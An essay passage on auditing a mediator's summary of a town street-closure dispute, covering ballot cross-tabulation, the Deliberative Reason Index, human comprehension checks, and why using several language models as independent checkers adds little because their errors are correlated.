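$$\frac{35}{40} - \frac{6}{40} = 87.5\% - 15\% = 72.5 \text{ points}.$$

The agreement on the five shared claims is real, but it accounts for almost none of the dispute. If the dispute depended on those claims, it should be much smaller among people who accept all five. It is only 1.5 points smaller, which is less than the effect of one vote in a group of 40.

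Next, the mediator sorts people by their answer to the sixth claim. Suppose that 43 of the 45 residents who accept it back the closure, and so do four of the five traders who accept it. Among those who reject it, one of the five residents and three of the 45 traders back the closure. The gap in support between residents and traders is then about 16 points among people who accept the claim and 13 among people who reject it, compared with 74 overall. Most of the difference between residents and traders is therefore associated with their answers to this claim, although two of the groups have only five people, so their percentages are uncertain. To find out whether the claim is a crux, the mediator still has to ask people whether changing their mind about it would change their vote on the closure.

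The headline "agreement on five points of six" could also describe a town with hardly any dispute. In such a town, the first five claims could be the same and the sixth could be "the bollards should be green", again accepted by 45 residents and 5 traders. If 44 residents and 42 traders backed the closure, the two sides would still agree on five points of six but would be only 4 points apart on it. The headline therefore doesn't measure the size of the dispute. A better report for the first town would be: "The two sides accept five claims. They differ by 74 points on the closure, and by 72.5 among people who accept all five."

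The Deliberative Reason Index serves a similar purpose without dividing people into sides. If $c$ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the considerations and $p$ is the correlation between their rankings of the options, the version Flechtner uses is

$$1 - 2 \times \text{the average of } |c - p| \text{ over all pairs}.$$

A low score means that the listed considerations don't explain what people want.

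Neither method can find a claim that nobody has written down. If the sixth claim had been missing, the gap of 72.5 points would have shown that something else divided the two sides, but not what. The audit also gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one, and it needs each person's ballot, not just the totals. A mediator could defeat it by auditing a bland policy that nearly everyone would back, such as "the council should improve the high street", so the audited policy must be the decision the council is about to take.

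### Checks that need people

The ballots show whether the numbers in a statement are accurate, but not whether anyone can understand it. To test that, the mediator can give the statement to people who know nothing about the dispute and ask them what each side wants, why, and roughly how many people want it. The mediator then compares their answers with the ballots and the original remarks.

Some readers will guess correctly, because it is easy to imagine why shopkeepers might oppose a street closure. A comparison group should therefore see only the question. If 12 of 20 people can describe the dispute from the question alone and 13 of 20 can with the statement, the statement has added almost nothing. Using a language model as the reader would cost less, but it would be a poor test, since the model has probably seen many arguments about street closures and could fill in whatever the mediator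 left out. Human readers, however, can't notice an omission, and may describe both positions perfectly from a text that leaves out the traders' main reason.

The people on each side are better placed to notice this. The mediator can show them the passage about their own position and ask whether it is accurate, whether it gives their main reason, and what is missing. Asking them directly is best because, in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, general-purpose language models' ratings of summaries never had a correlation above 0.4 with human ratings. The mediator should separately report the answers of people who differ from most of their own side, such as the seven traders who back the closure.

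This check misses people who don't realise that their arguments are rare. To find them, the mediator has to search the original remarks as well as ask who feels left out. People may also accept a weak version of their case if the other side had the better writer. Each side may find its own paragraph accurate even when the full text hides the conflict, because nobody has asked them about the text as a whole.

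Finally, a second person can decompose the dispute from the original remarks, without seeing the first map. If both people find a disagreement about whether safer walking is worth a 10% loss, the result depends less on one mediator's choices. If the second person instead finds a disagreement about who should pay, the first may have missed something, or the dispute may have two cores. The flag should then include both disagreements until further questioning shows whether one explains the other.

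It is easy to have another language model do this check, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set of tests and 60% in another, roughly twice the baseline or more. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, so this check could become weaker as models improve.

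A study of forecasting shows how little a second or third model may add. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If $k$ forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation $r$, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

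$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Finding the core of a dispute is a different task, and the correlation there could be higher or lower. But three models that name the same core will look like three witnesses, and Enríquez and colleagues note that people tend to treat related sources as independent and become overconfident as a result.

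The second attempt is safer if a person makes it, preferably one chosen by the side that expects to lose, because that side has the strongest reason to look for what the first mediator missed. Even this person will miss the van drivers if both attempts start from the same remarks and nobody asked the drivers.
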